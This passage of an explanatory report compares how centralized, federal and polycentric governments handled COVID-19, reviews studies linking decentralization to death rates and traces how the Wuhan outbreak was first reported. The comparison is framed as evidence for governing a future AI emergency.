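# Centralized and decentralized government responses to COVID-19 as evidence for governing an AI emergency

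## What do centralized, decentralized and polycentric mean in a crisis?

COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020 and went on to kill millions of people. Nearly every government faced it within a few months, but they divided the authority to respond very differently. In some countries the national cabinet decided when schools closed, and in others state governors or regional premiers did. Political scientists and economists have since used these differences to study the old question of whether it is better for one body or many to make decisions in an emergency.

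Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019. On 30 January 2020 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared a public health emergency of international concern. This is the formal alert under the International Health Regulations, the binding treaty on outbreaks that cross borders. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and within weeks most governments had closed schools and businesses. Cases in Europe fell over the summer and rose again in a second wave that autumn. Vaccination campaigns began in December 2020. More contagious variants followed, notably Delta in 2021 and Omicron from November that year. Most countries lifted their remaining restrictions during 2022.

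An AI emergency would be a fast-moving event in which AI systems, or people using them, cause or threaten severe harm in several countries. People who study how governments might handle one have no pandemic-scale case to examine. COVID-19 is a recent emergency in which many governments had to act within days on poor information, and it left unusually full records.

### Forms of state and polycentric governance

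Most countries are unitary states, in which regional governments hold only the powers that the national government grants them. In France, for example, the national government merged 22 regions into 13 in 2015. In a federation, such as the United States, a constitution divides authority between the national and regional governments, and the national government cannot take back the regions' share on its own. The OECD's *Understanding decentralisation systems* counts 25 federations among the 193 members of the United Nations. About 40% of the world's people live in these federations.

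Both unitary and federal states can be decentralized, to varying degrees. Political decentralization concerns authority. The United Kingdom is unitary, but since 1998 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have had their own elected legislatures and governments. Fiscal decentralization concerns money, and Canada leads on this measure. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reports that Canadian provinces and municipalities raised 55% of all tax revenue in 2019, against an average of about 20% in OECD countries. Spending figures can overstate local control. Danish local governments pay out large sums in welfare benefits, but the OECD points out that they have little say over who receives them.

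Polycentric governance means several decision centres that act independently but take account of one another under some shared rules. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues brought the idea into the study of government with a paper on American metropolitan areas, where many cities, counties and special districts overlapped (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961). Reformers of the time called this organized chaos and wanted one dominant metropolitan government. Ostrom and his colleagues argued that formally independent governments can still work as a system if they compete, make agreements and have somewhere to take their disputes.

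Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, tested the idea on police forces, irrigation systems and forests. Her police studies of the 1970s found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Radio communication and crime laboratories, however, worked more efficiently where only a few bodies provided them, so the best size of provider depended on the task, even within one public service.

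Germany in 2020 is a fair example of polycentric governance in a pandemic. Its 16 states kept their power over restrictions, and their premiers met regularly with the chancellor to agree on common measures. A federation whose states ignore each other also has many centres, but lacks the mutual adjustment that makes governance polycentric. Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and colleagues explain in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* (2023) that scholars disagree about whether the definition should include good coordination. It is better to leave good coordination out, because otherwise every failure would count as not truly polycentric and the theory could never be wrong. Their review of the research found that polycentric governance had both good and bad results, mostly in studies that covered two years or less.

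### Legal form and actual crisis management

Whether a state is unitary or federal does not reliably show who runs its emergencies. Italy is unitary but leaves health care largely to its regions, and neighbouring Lombardy and Veneto took different approaches to testing and hospital care during the first wave. Some federations centralized their responses within weeks.

*Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis* (Kleider and Toubeau, 2024) traces these shifts in 13 democracies. For each month of 2020, it scores how much power regional governments had to set restrictions such as school closures and event bans, based on constitutions, emergency laws, official announcements and press reports. A score of 0 means regions could neither tighten nor loosen the national rules. A score of 3 means regions made the rules and the national government offered little more than guidance.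 The table shows nine of the countries.

| Country | Legal form | Regional power, first wave | Regional power, summer 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Unitary | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | Unitary | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | Unitary, close to federal in practice | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Unitary | 3 | 3 |
| Switzerland | Federal | 0 | 2 |
| Austria | Federal | 1 | 2 |
| Belgium | Federal | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | Federal | 3 | 3 |
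| United States | Federal | 3 | 3 |

Eight of the 13 countries cut regional powers during the first wave, though France, Japan and Norway had little to cut. Switzerland's cantons have extensive powers and normally lead on public health, but a 2012 epidemics law let the federal government declare an "extraordinary situation" on 16 March 2020 and issue orders without consulting them. The extraordinary situation lasted until mid-June. Austria, Belgium, Italy and Spain also restored regional powers over the summer, and all of these except Spain centralized again in the autumn, less sharply than before. The United Kingdom scored as high as the United States all year because its devolved governments set their own restrictions.

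These scores record who held the legal power to restrict daily life. They do not cover hospitals, purchasing or how well governments used their powers. Regional and local governments can also have influence by taking part in national decisions. The Emergency Governance Initiative's *Multilevel Governance and COVID-19 Emergency Coordination* (2021), a review of 14 countries, found that South Korea's regions and districts joined the daily meetings of the national disaster headquarters at the height of the pandemic. Regional and local governments in that unitary state arguably had more formal influence on national strategy than American states had. So dividing countries into federations and unitary states may be a poor guide to which ones acted alike.

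### The case for one centre

The main argument for a single centre is that regional governments have little reason to consider spillovers, the effects of their action or inaction on people elsewhere. Suppose that closing bars for a month would cost a region 10 million euros but prevent illness worth 7 million at home and another 6 million in the region next door. The country as a whole would gain 3 million, but the region that closed its bars would lose 3 million, so a government that answers only to its own voters keeps them open. If every region reasons this way, the country ends up with too few restrictions. Closing bars can also harm the region next door by sending drinkers across the border. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American counties in which the benefit to neighbours outweighed this harm.

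The centre can sometimes address spillovers without taking over the decision. In the example, a national payment of a little over 3 million euros would lead the region to close its bars voluntarily. Economists call a payment that rises with the region's spending a matching grant. But someone has to estimate the spillover first, and nobody can do so with much confidence during a new epidemic. Agrawal and colleagues also note that no finite matching rate is high enough when spillovers are extremely large.

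In a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, described in the same review, regions should decide policy when spillovers between them are weak, and the centre should decide when spillovers are strong. The rule weighs spillovers against the value of letting policy differ from place to place, and in an epidemic both are large. Infections cross borders easily, but one city may be overwhelmed while another has almost no cases. Agrawal and colleagues therefore favour a national government that sets different restrictions for different regions.

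That answer assumes that the centre is well informed and fair. In a second version of the Besley and Coate model, where the centre can treat regions differently, politicians may favour the regions they come from. The centre may also choose the wrong policy. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation that the federal government could have prevented over two-thirds of American deaths in the first wave by copying the earliest and strictest states. If it had copied the most relaxed states instead, it would have imposed their policy on everyone.

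Economies of scale are another argument for centralization. Unit costs fall as volume grows, so one national buyer of vaccines can bargain harder than a dozen regional ones, and one laboratory can check a new test for the whole country. A single government can also give the public one message, although it may fail to do so. *Centralised or multi-level*, Gaskell and Stoker's April 2020 comparison of England and Switzerland, notes that England's health advice line contradicted ministers for a time. The government also told building sites to close if workers could not stay two metres apart, then withdrew the guidance within hours.

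Centralized governments can also decide faster. A cabinet can decide in an afternoon, while a council of regional leaders has to find a date, hear everyone out and bargain. When an epidemic doubles every few days, a week of bargaining can mean several times as many infections.

### The case for many centres

Paniagua and Rayamajhee (2021), in *A polycentric approach for pandemic governance*, argue that no single level of government is best suited to handle every part of a pandemic. They use Elinor Ostrom's idea of nested externalities, in which one action creates harms or benefits at several scales at once. For example, the owner of a crowded bar can reduce the risk to customers inside by limiting numbers. But some customers go on to a second bar, whose owner doesn't know where they have been, and that risk calls for a citywide rule. Others take a train home to another region. The level of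 government best suited to respond also changes as the outbreak moves.

Their other main idea is co-production, which means that citizens help to produce public health. They argue that the work of officials and citizens can be either substitutes or complements. In rubbish collection the two are substitutes, because a household can take its own waste to the tip. In education they are complements, because a teacher achieves nothing without some effort from the pupil. Social distancing has elements of both. Citizens could in theory keep apart without any government, but no government can do it for them, and in practice people need shared information to know when and how. Harsh enforcement may raise compliance for a while and then drive out the voluntary effort that the policy depends on.

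In Dallas, a charity for homeless people suggested that the city open its empty convention centre as a shelter, and supplied the staff that the city could not hire. In the Chinese province of Zhejiang, more than 34,000 community organizations mobilized about 2.8 million volunteers for contact tracing, deliveries and meals. These examples are mostly success stories, so they are better evidence that co-production happens than that it decides outcomes. Zhejiang also had a forceful provincial government, so its case supports cooperation between the state and local groups more than a weak state.

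The most familiar argument for having many centres is local knowledge. A mayor is more likely than a minister to know which factory has an outbreak and whom the workers trust. Many centres can also try different policies at the same time. If ten regions set different rules for schools, all ten can learn from the results, provided that somebody compares them and the regions pay attention. A single national policy allows no such comparison, and its mistakes affect the whole country.

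Having many centres of decision-making also avoids a single point of failure. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed COVID-19 as a little flu. In the state of Santa Catarina, a consortium of 109 municipalities set up its own platform to spread accurate information and find supplies. Paniagua and Rayamajhee concede that nobody has managed to measure how far this slowed the virus. Local governments could limit the damage from a failing national government but could not replace it, and Brazil's death toll was among the highest in the world.

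The same paper acknowledges that polycentric governance has drawbacks. When responsibilities overlap, officials can leave the work to others and then blame them for the result. Where trust is low, voluntary cooperation may never start. The paper also holds that polycentric order emerges over time and cannot be planned, which makes it hard for a government to adopt once an epidemic is under way. It argues mainly against a planner who applies one rule everywhere, while Agrawal and colleagues defend a centre that varies its rules by region. They still disagree about whether such a centre can learn enough about local conditions quickly enough, and whether people will do as it asks.

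### Four yardsticks and a count of deaths

Speed is the number of days between a warning and the first binding measure that could slow the threat. Counting to the publication of a plan rather than to a binding restriction can change which government appears faster. Gaskell and Stoker contrast the British government, which published a plan on 3 March 2020, when it had 51 known cases, with the Swiss federal government, which took charge only after 1,176 cases. But Swiss restaurants closed on 17 March, while British ones stayed open until 20 March.

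Error correction means noticing that a policy is wrong and changing it. We measure it by the time from the first good evidence against the policy to the change. That evidence can look clearer in hindsight than it was, so meeting minutes and scientific advice from the time are the best guide to what officials could have known.

Duplication occurs when several bodies do the same job without using each other's work. Researchers can measure it by counting parallel purchases, separate data systems, or clinical trials that are each too small to be conclusive. Some duplication is useful because a second laboratory can take over if the first one's test fails. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the extra capacity ever served as a backup.

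A coordination failure occurs when separate decisions leave everyone worse off than an available agreement would have. Signs include prices rising as public buyers outbid each other, contradictory rules on two sides of a border, and tasks that go undone because each level of government leaves them to another.

These yardsticks describe how governments worked. To measure the human result, researchers prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. If a region normally has 10,000 deaths in a spring and one year has 12,500, its excess mortality is 2,500, or 25%. Confirmed COVID-19 deaths are harder to compare because they depend on how many people a country tests and what its doctors write on death certificates. Belgium, for example, included suspected cases in care homes from early on, and so looked worse than neighbours that did not.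 For 2020 and 2021, the WHO estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide, nearly three times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported.

Excess mortality also has weaknesses. It includes people who died because hospitals postponed their treatment, and it subtracts those whom restrictions saved from influenza or road accidents. The expected number of deaths is an estimate, and many poorer countries do not register all deaths even in normal years. Excess mortality cannot separate the effect of a government's structure from that of an older population, an early outbreak or bad luck.

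## Did federal countries suffer more COVID-19 deaths than unitary ones?

If federal countries suffered more COVID-19 deaths than unitary ones, the difference was probably small. One estimate, that federations had about seven times as many deaths, appears to come from a data error. Studies that count deaths per person find smaller differences, which change with the date and the measure. Most of this research uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome such as deaths varies with one factor when others, such as the age of the population, are held constant.

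### The sevenfold difference

Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared COVID-19 cases and deaths in 80 countries up to the end of 2020. In their regression on the natural logarithm of deaths, being a federation has a coefficient of 1.955, which implies about seven times as many deaths (e^1.955 ≈ 7.1) as in an otherwise similar unitary state. They attribute the difference to friction in federations, where more bodies have to agree on a policy and regional governments may then carry it out poorly. The result held when they excluded autocracies.

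They describe their outcome as deaths per thousand people and report 351 for the United States, 195 for Brazil and 149 for India. If 351 of every thousand Americans had died, the country would have lost more than 100 million people. The table compares these figures with the official death tolls.

| Country | Published figure, "per thousand" | Deaths this would imply | Official deaths by end of 2020 | Actual deaths per thousand people |
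|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 351 | 116 million | about 350,000 | 1.06 |
| Brazil | 195 | 42 million | about 195,000 | 0.92 |
| India | 149 | 206 million | about 149,000 | 0.11 |

The published figures match each country's total deaths in thousands, which is the result of dividing the death toll by 1,000 instead of by the population in thousands.

The regression seems to use the same totals. For a unitary state with typical values for the other variables (3.5 effective political parties, 12% of people aged 65 or over, 100 people per square kilometre, and the average score of 0.86 on the measure of how abruptly governments changed policy), the published equation predicts about 1.2. For an otherwise identical federation, it predicts about 8.7. That would be eight times the American rate if it meant deaths per thousand people, but 8,700 deaths would be an unremarkable total.

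The regression uses total deaths as its outcome but does not control for population. Suppose everyone had the same risk r of dying of COVID-19, whatever kind of state they lived in. A country of N people would have D = rN deaths, so log D = log r + log N. Because the regression leaves out N, the federal coefficient would reflect the difference in population between federations and unitary states. If federations were typically seven times as populous as unitary states, the coefficient would be log 7, or 1.95, even though federalism had no effect on deaths.

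Federations are larger. Among 35 OECD countries, the typical federation has about 37 million people and the typical unitary state about 13 million (these are geometric means, the right average for a regression on logarithms). The gap is wider in a worldwide sample, where the federations include India, Brazil and Russia. Shafi and Mallinson control for population density, but this does not control for population size. India is about as densely populated as the Netherlands but has about 80 times as many people.

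The reported sample size is also inconsistent. The table lists 80 countries for every regression, but the degrees of freedom reported for the federal coefficient imply about 140. Shafi and Mallinson have posted their data, so anyone can rerun the analysis with deaths per person. Until someone does, the sevenfold figure is not evidence that people in federations were more likely to die.

### Deaths per person

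In *La gestión de la pandemia en países federales y no federales*, Cameron (2021) ranked those 35 OECD countries from fewest to most deaths per million people in January 2021, before vaccines could have made much difference. He counted nine as federations. Among the federations, Australia came third with 36 deaths per million, the United States thirtieth with 1,244 and Belgium last with 1,796. Four of the five countries with the lowest death rates were unitary (New Zealand, South Korea, Japan and Norway), as were four of the five with the highest (Italy, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and Slovenia). Cameron saw no clear pattern, except perhaps a very slight tendency for federations to rank nearer the bottom.

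In Cameron's table, the nine federations averaged 928 deaths per million and the 26 unitary states 714. The difference of 214 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 190, so chance could easily have produced it. It also depends on how borderline cases are classified. Cameron counts Spain as a federation, though it is legally a unitary state, and moving it to the other group reduces the difference to 167.

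Cameron blames Belgium's result mainly on its government. Responsibilities were split among overlapping regions and language communities, and a caretaker cabinet had run the country for a year when the virus arrived. For the United Kingdom, he blames national leaders in London and suggests that more devolution might have helped. In his account, Belgium's fragmented government and the United Kingdom's dominant central government ended up near each other at the bottom of the list.

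In *The role of subnational autonomy in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Del Bo (2021) found a clearer link between decentralization and deaths. The study compares reported deaths per million in about 70 countries on four dates between July 2020 and February 2021, controlling for income, the share of people over 70, hospital beds, population density and the quality of institutions. In July 2020, the average country had 135 deaths per million, and federations had about 90 more than comparable unitary states. That difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and on the three later dates Del Bo could not distinguish it from zero.

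The link was stronger with the Regional Authority Index, which scores how much power regions have over their own territory and over national decisions. A country one standard deviation (about 10 points) higher on the index had roughly 84 more deaths per million in July 2020, or about 60% of the average death rate at the time. By February 2021 the gap had grown to about 110 deaths per million, but this was only about 17% of the average, which had risen to 655. The link with the index also held when Del Bo allowed for large countries having more deaths.

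This is the best statistical evidence that decentralization went with higher death rates. Its weakness is that the virus reached countries at different times. Belgium, Italy and Spain all score high on the index, and all had severe outbreaks in the spring of 2020, before most governments understood the threat. The Czech Republic, a unitary state, was among the most successful countries in the first wave, but by March 2021 its infection rate was close to a record. As the virus spread to countries that had escaped the first wave, the link between decentralization and death rates weakened. We would expect this if early outbreaks, rather than regional power, explained much of the original gap.

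### European regions after the first wave

González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas (2025), in *Has regional decentralisation saved lives during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared regions within Europe, where countries are more alike. Across 177 regions in the first wave, from March to September 2020, a country's score on the Regional Authority Index had no statistically significant link with COVID-19 deaths in its regions. They then compared deaths from all causes in 2021 with deaths in 2020 in 141 regions. Mortality rose less in countries where regions had more power, and they conclude that coordinated decentralization saved lives.

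In this comparison, a bad first year makes the second look good. Suppose two regions each expect 1,000 deaths a year. One has 1,200 deaths in 2020 and 1,100 in 2021, so its mortality falls. The other has 1,000 and then 1,050, so its mortality rises, even though it loses 250 fewer people over the two years. Something similar happened in Europe, where mortality fell in every Belgian region and rose in every Danish and Norwegian one. But by January 2021 Belgium had lost 1,796 people per million to COVID-19, against 328 in Denmark and 102 in Norway.

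The number of regions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The index has a single value for each country, so 141 regions provide at most 16 separate readings of it. González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas tried to account for other differences between countries by using instrumental variables. This technique uses only the part of regional power that outside factors predict, in this case land area and land development. It works only if those factors affect deaths solely through regional power, and the paper's own statistical test casts doubt on that. Large, thinly built-up regions may well have fewer infections for other reasons.

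They also studied Spain, which began with a uniform national lockdown, moved to central management with rules that varied by region, and gave the regions more control from May 2021. They measured the burden in quality-adjusted life years, which count the years of life lost and give less weight to years in poor health. For every 10,000 such years in the population, an average province lost 0.64 a week during the lockdown, 0.56 under central management and 0.51 after powers returned to the regions. But the last period coincided with mass vaccination, and the figures include deaths from other causes as well as COVID-19. The region a province was in explained 56% to 57% of the variation between provinces in all three periods, so there is little sign that changing who governed altered the geographic pattern of losses.

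### Regional powers without money

Economists who compared 445 regions in 26 OECD countries argue that unfunded mandates, rather than decentralization itself, were associated with higher mortality in 2020 and 2021. An unfunded mandate gives a regional government a responsibility without the money to carry it out. The economists measured excess mortality by comparing weekly deaths in each region with the 2015–2019 average.

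No agency publishes a count of unfunded mandates, so the economists built an index. They measured political authority (P) with the non-financial parts of the Regional Authority Index, and fiscal decentralization (F) with regional spending per person. They put both on a common scale, where 0 is the average region and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The index is the difference:

U = P − F

A region with a lot of authority and little money, say P = 1 and F = −1, scores 2. A region with equal amounts of both scores 0, whether it has a lot of each or very little.

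Political decentralization and spending decentralization, taken separately, were each associated with lower excess mortality over the two years. When the economists put the mismatch between the two in a regression with either one, a larger mismatch was significantly associated with higher excess mortality, and the decentralization measure had no significant association. They concluded that the mismatch mattered rather than the degree of decentralization.

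That conclusion does not follow. Leaving out the control variables, their regression with U and F is

Y = a + bU + cF

where Y is excess mortality. Replacing U with P − F gives

Y = a + bP + (c − b)F

This is a regression on political authority and spending. It makes the same predictions as the original, so the index adds no information, but the coefficients have different meanings. In the rewritten version, b is the link between political authority and mortality among regions that spend the same amount, and c − b is the link between spending and mortality among regions with the same authority. If c is close to zero, the coefficient on spending is about −b.

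A positive b therefore means that more authority went with higher excess mortality when spending was equal, and more spending went with lower excess mortality when authority was equal. The coefficient c measures how excess mortality differs when both are one standard deviation higher. The economists could not distinguish c from zero, but their results suggest that both kinds of decentralization mattered, in opposite directions.

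It is still plausible that a region that has to run hospitals and trace contacts will do worse if it cannot pay for staff. But spending per person also reflects how rich a region is and which services it provides, so a high score on U may not mean that a mandate went unfunded. The regions that combined high scores with high excess mortality included Mexican states, American states and Polish provinces, which differ in many other ways. The economists controlled for regional income and broad world region, which helps but cannot remove every such difference. They also treated regions of the same country as independent observations, although those regions share a national government and often have the same authority score, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

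The timing of the results may matter more for a sudden emergency. In the first half of 2020, neither fiscal decentralization, political decentralization nor unfunded mandates had a significant link with excess mortality. National government effectiveness, a World Bank score based on how people judge the quality of public services and the officials who run them, had a significant link with a large coefficient. The link with unfunded mandates appeared in the second half of 2020 and continued through 2021. The economists suggest that every region was unprepared at first, and that those with enough money then learned faster. On this evidence, a competent national government mattered more in the first months than the formal division of powers.

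### Trust, corruption and preparedness

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The study estimated total infections, including undetected ones, and the share of infected people who died. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and fatality rates for factors such as age and underlying health. It then tested the adjusted rates against a long list of indicators, one at a time.

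Countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government for 7.4%. If the links are causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Pandemic preparedness scores predicted neither infections nor the share of infected people who died. *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), from IHME, the University of Washington institute that led the study, gives some examples. The United States and France had high preparedness scores and did badly, while the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores and fewer infections and deaths.

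Bollyky and colleagues included indicators of democracy, corruption, populism, state fragility and government effectiveness, but not of how a country divides authority between national and regional governments. Their study therefore cannot show that state structure was unimportant. It does identify trust between people as a factor that comparisons of federal and unitary states should take into account. Denmark, Norway and Finland are all unitary, and people there trust each other more than in most countries. Their low death rates may owe more to that trust than to their form of state.

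The trust findings are also limited because low trust often goes together with inequality and corruption, and tests of one indicator at a time cannot separate them. The basic conditions in the model left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. Government effectiveness was strongly linked to excess mortality in OECD regions but did not predict infections in this larger group of countries. The two studies used different outcomes and countries, so they may both be right, but the importance of an effective national government is less certain than the regional results alone suggest.

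### Uneven death counts within federations

Any comparison of reported deaths assumes that countries count them in roughly the same way. In many federations, regional authorities collect the figures, and the quality varies within the country as well. Some American states counted probable COVID-19 deaths, while others counted only laboratory-confirmed ones. Official figures in some Russian regions stayed suspiciously flat for weeks. In June 2021 the Indian state of Bihar raised its death toll from about 5,400 to more than 9,400 after a court ordered a review.

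Such gaps can change a ranking. The WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths across India in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official COVID-19 toll. In Cameron's table, Mexico has the seventh-lowest case rate among the 35 countries but the ninth-highest death rate. Its deaths equal 8% of its recorded cases, compared with 2.4% in Germany. Mexico probably missed most of its infections, and a country that tests so little will also miss deaths.

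Undercounting can favour either form of state. Poor records in India and Russia make federations look better than they were, but several secretive autocracies are unitary. Turkmenistan had not reported a single case almost two years into the pandemic, and high-quality estimates put China's early deaths at up to three times the official figure. Del Bo suggests that decentralized countries may also detect more of their cases and deaths and so appear to do worse. The comparison of 445 regions avoids many of these problems by using excess mortality, but it covers only OECD countries and so leaves out India, Brazil and Russia.

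### Few federations and misleading labels

Even with perfect data, there would be very few federations to study. Del Bo's data include 20 federations and 69 unitary states, and by February 2021 the standard deviation in deaths between countries was 543 per million. With those numbers, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference larger than about 270 deaths per million, or 40% of the average. It would probably fail to detect a federal disadvantage of 10% or 20%, which would mean many thousands of deaths in a large country. A statistically insignificant result therefore rules out only a very large effect.

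Sampling more regions does not solve the problem when the question is about national constitutions, because the number of constitutions stays the same. Many countries also became federations because they were large or deeply divided by language or region, and either trait could affect an epidemic directly.

Regional Authority Index scores date from before the pandemic, and many governments changed the division of powers once it began. Spain ranks among Europe's most decentralized countries, but its national government controlled restrictions during the deadliest weeks of spring 2020. A regression that uses these scores therefore treats deaths that occurred under central control as evidence about decentralization.

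Federations were generally no more reluctant than other countries to impose restrictions. Shvetsova, VanDusky-Allen and colleagues scored the public health rules of 73 countries from 0 to 1 in *Federal Institutions and Strategic Policy Responses to COVID-19 Pandemic*. On 24 April 2020, the 19 federations averaged 0.69 and the other countries 0.56. Regional governments set many more of the rules in federations, where their own rules alone scored 0.28, compared with 0.02 elsewhere. In some federations the national government set nearly all the rules, and in others it left most of them to the regions. Stricter rules may partly reflect worse outbreaks, and a score for one day in April does not show which countries acted first. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that federations had more deaths because their governments could not agree to act.

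Scoring who actually held power each month, as Kleider and Toubeau did for 13 democracies, would be more accurate than classifying countries as federal or unitary by their constitutions. But governments often centralized when infections were rising fast, so deaths would be high in the months when the centre was in charge, even if its decisions were saving lives. To judge those decisions, researchers have to look at what officials knew and when they acted on it.

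## Who noticed the outbreak first, and through which channels?

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the outbreak first, in the last week of December 2019. China had a computer network for sending such warnings straight to Beijing, but their reports did not go through it. China's disease control agency and the WHO instead learned of the outbreak by 31 December through chat groups, leaked notices and disease-news services. The Chinese government then took almost three weeks to confirm that the virus spread between people.

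### The official reporting system

SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and Chinese officials waited more than two months to report it. Afterwards the government spent 700 million yuan on a network that let hospitals report infections directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), according to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*. The network reached 98% of medical institutions at county level and above and cut the average reporting time from five days to four hours.

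Doctors could use the reporting system even for an illness they couldn't name. They were supposed to log a "pneumonia of unknown etiology" when a patient had a fever, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a low or normal white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. More than five such cases in one area would automatically trigger a China CDC investigation, as Echowall explains.

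The network had worked before. In November 2019, China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald. Yang (2026), a political scientist who has studied the COVID-19 outbreak in detail, notes that Wuhan also had leading hospitals and scientists who had worked on coronaviruses for years.

On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist at a Wuhan hospital, reported three members of one family with the same unexplained pneumonia. She thought they were unlikely to have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious. The same day a genomics company, Vision Medicals, phoned another Wuhan hospital to say that one of its patients had a new coronavirus. By 29 December Zhang's hospital had seven cases, enough to trigger an investigation, and it reported them to the city and provincial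 health commissions.

The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020) attributes this to the chain of command. The reporting network was designed to get around local officials, but hospital heads had to approve any direct report, and they answered to the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission, which answered to the city government. Some doctors also said later that they were unsure how to log the early cases.

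### 30 and 31 December, hour by hour

Wuhan's health commission triggered the leak when it wrote to the city's hospitals. The times below are in Wuhan time and come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology prepared for the US Congress.

| Time | Signal | Content | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Dec, 3:10 p.m. | Health commission's first notice to hospitals | Unexplained pneumonia linked to the Huanan seafood market; hospitals to report cases by 4 p.m. | Someone leaked it online within 12 minutes |
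| About 4 p.m. | Photo of a laboratory report, sent by Ai Fen, an emergency doctor, to a former classmate and colleagues | A positive test for SARS, circled in red | It spread among doctors; her hospital rebuked her on 2 January |
| 5:43 p.m. | Message from Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, to former classmates | "7 confirmed SARS cases" from the market | It spread online; police reprimanded him on 3 January |
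| 6:50 p.m. | Health commission's second notice | How to manage and track the patients | Someone leaked it within 10 minutes |
| 31 Dec, 10:16 a.m. | Article by Yicai, a state-owned news outlet | Confirmation, from the commission's hotline, that the notices were genuine | Other media and disease-news services picked it up |
| 12:59 p.m. | Post on ProMED, an international disease-news service | Translated Chinese reports and a request for information | WHO headquarters asked its China office to follow up |
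| 1:38 p.m. | Health commission's first public bulletin | 27 cases, seven of them serious | The WHO's China office informed its regional office |

Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, was among those who learned of the outbreak from the leak. He saw the notices in group chats on the evening of 30 December and phoned Wuhan, according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). Emergency teams from Beijing were in the city the next day. If Zhang's hospital had entered its seven cases on 29 December, Gao could have known about a day earlier. Logging every unexplained case might have gained several more days, since hospitals had begun on 16 December to admit patients later found to have COVID-19.

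The laboratory had mistaken the new virus for SARS, and both doctors repeated the error in their messages, so Li's seven "confirmed" cases were not SARS. But SARS was still a good guide to what doctors should do, and Ai said she had shared the report to remind colleagues to protect themselves. On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading "inaccurate information", and national television repeated the warning. In enforcing a rule against false rumours, the police punished people for getting the name of the virus wrong even though they were right about the danger.

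ProMED is a free service, founded in 1994, whose specialist moderators check and comment on outbreak reports from around the world. In ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), the moderator compared the online chatter to the rumours that accompanied the SARS outbreak and asked whether doctors had tested for influenza, legionnaires' disease and SARS. The moderator also praised the local government's transparency, though that judgement did not last. Some scientists abroad relied on the service. In an account held in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one described learning of the Wuhan cases from ProMED before discussing them with Gao.

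### The WHO's sources and Taiwan's email

The WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's report on a review requested by WHO member states. The WHO's software for scanning open sources picked up the ProMED post, its China office found the Wuhan health commission's bulletin, and Taiwan's disease control agency sent an email. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. The WHO later revised its timeline to clarify that its China office had found the bulletin on a website, as AFP reported in Dawn.

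In April 2020, Taiwan and the United States accused the WHO of ignoring Taiwan's email, which they said warned of human-to-human transmission. The text, printed in The Hindu, has no such explicit warning. Taiwanese officials wrote that news reports indicated at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia, that the Chinese authorities believed it was not SARS, and that the patients were in isolation. They asked the WHO for any further information.

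Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) argues that specialists could infer the risk from the email, because "atypical pneumonia" commonly means SARS in China and doctors isolate patients who may be infectious. That is a fair reading, but the Chinese press reports that ProMED had translated already mentioned the isolation. The email added an experienced agency's concern but no new evidence. The WHO replied that it had forwarded the message to its experts, and China CDC sent Taiwan a press release. Taiwan began screening passengers from Wuhan that same day.

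The WHO's regional office asked China for more information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed the WHO that day on 44 cases, and on 5 January the WHO alerted every government. The Independent Panel contrasts the speed of news with the speed of official procedure. News of the outbreak had spread around the world in a day, while the official steps of asking, verifying and notifying took five more days.

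### From 1 to 20 January

By New Year's Day, anyone following disease news could know that Wuhan had a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, but not whether it spread between people. Wuhan's authorities were counting cases in a way that hid the answer. On 30 December, a joint investigation team defined a case as a pneumonia patient with exposure to the Huanan market, or a family member of such a person. This excluded patients who had caught the virus from a stranger elsewhere in the city. From 4 January, the city moved only patients with market exposure to its designated hospital, according to *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which draws on Yang's book about the outbreak.

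Hospitals kept finding contrary evidence. On 3 January doctors at Zhongnan Hospital identified an infected family of three, none of whom had been to the market. On 9 January the hospital finally submitted two cases through the national reporting system. The system showed that the submission had succeeded, but the cases then disappeared from it.

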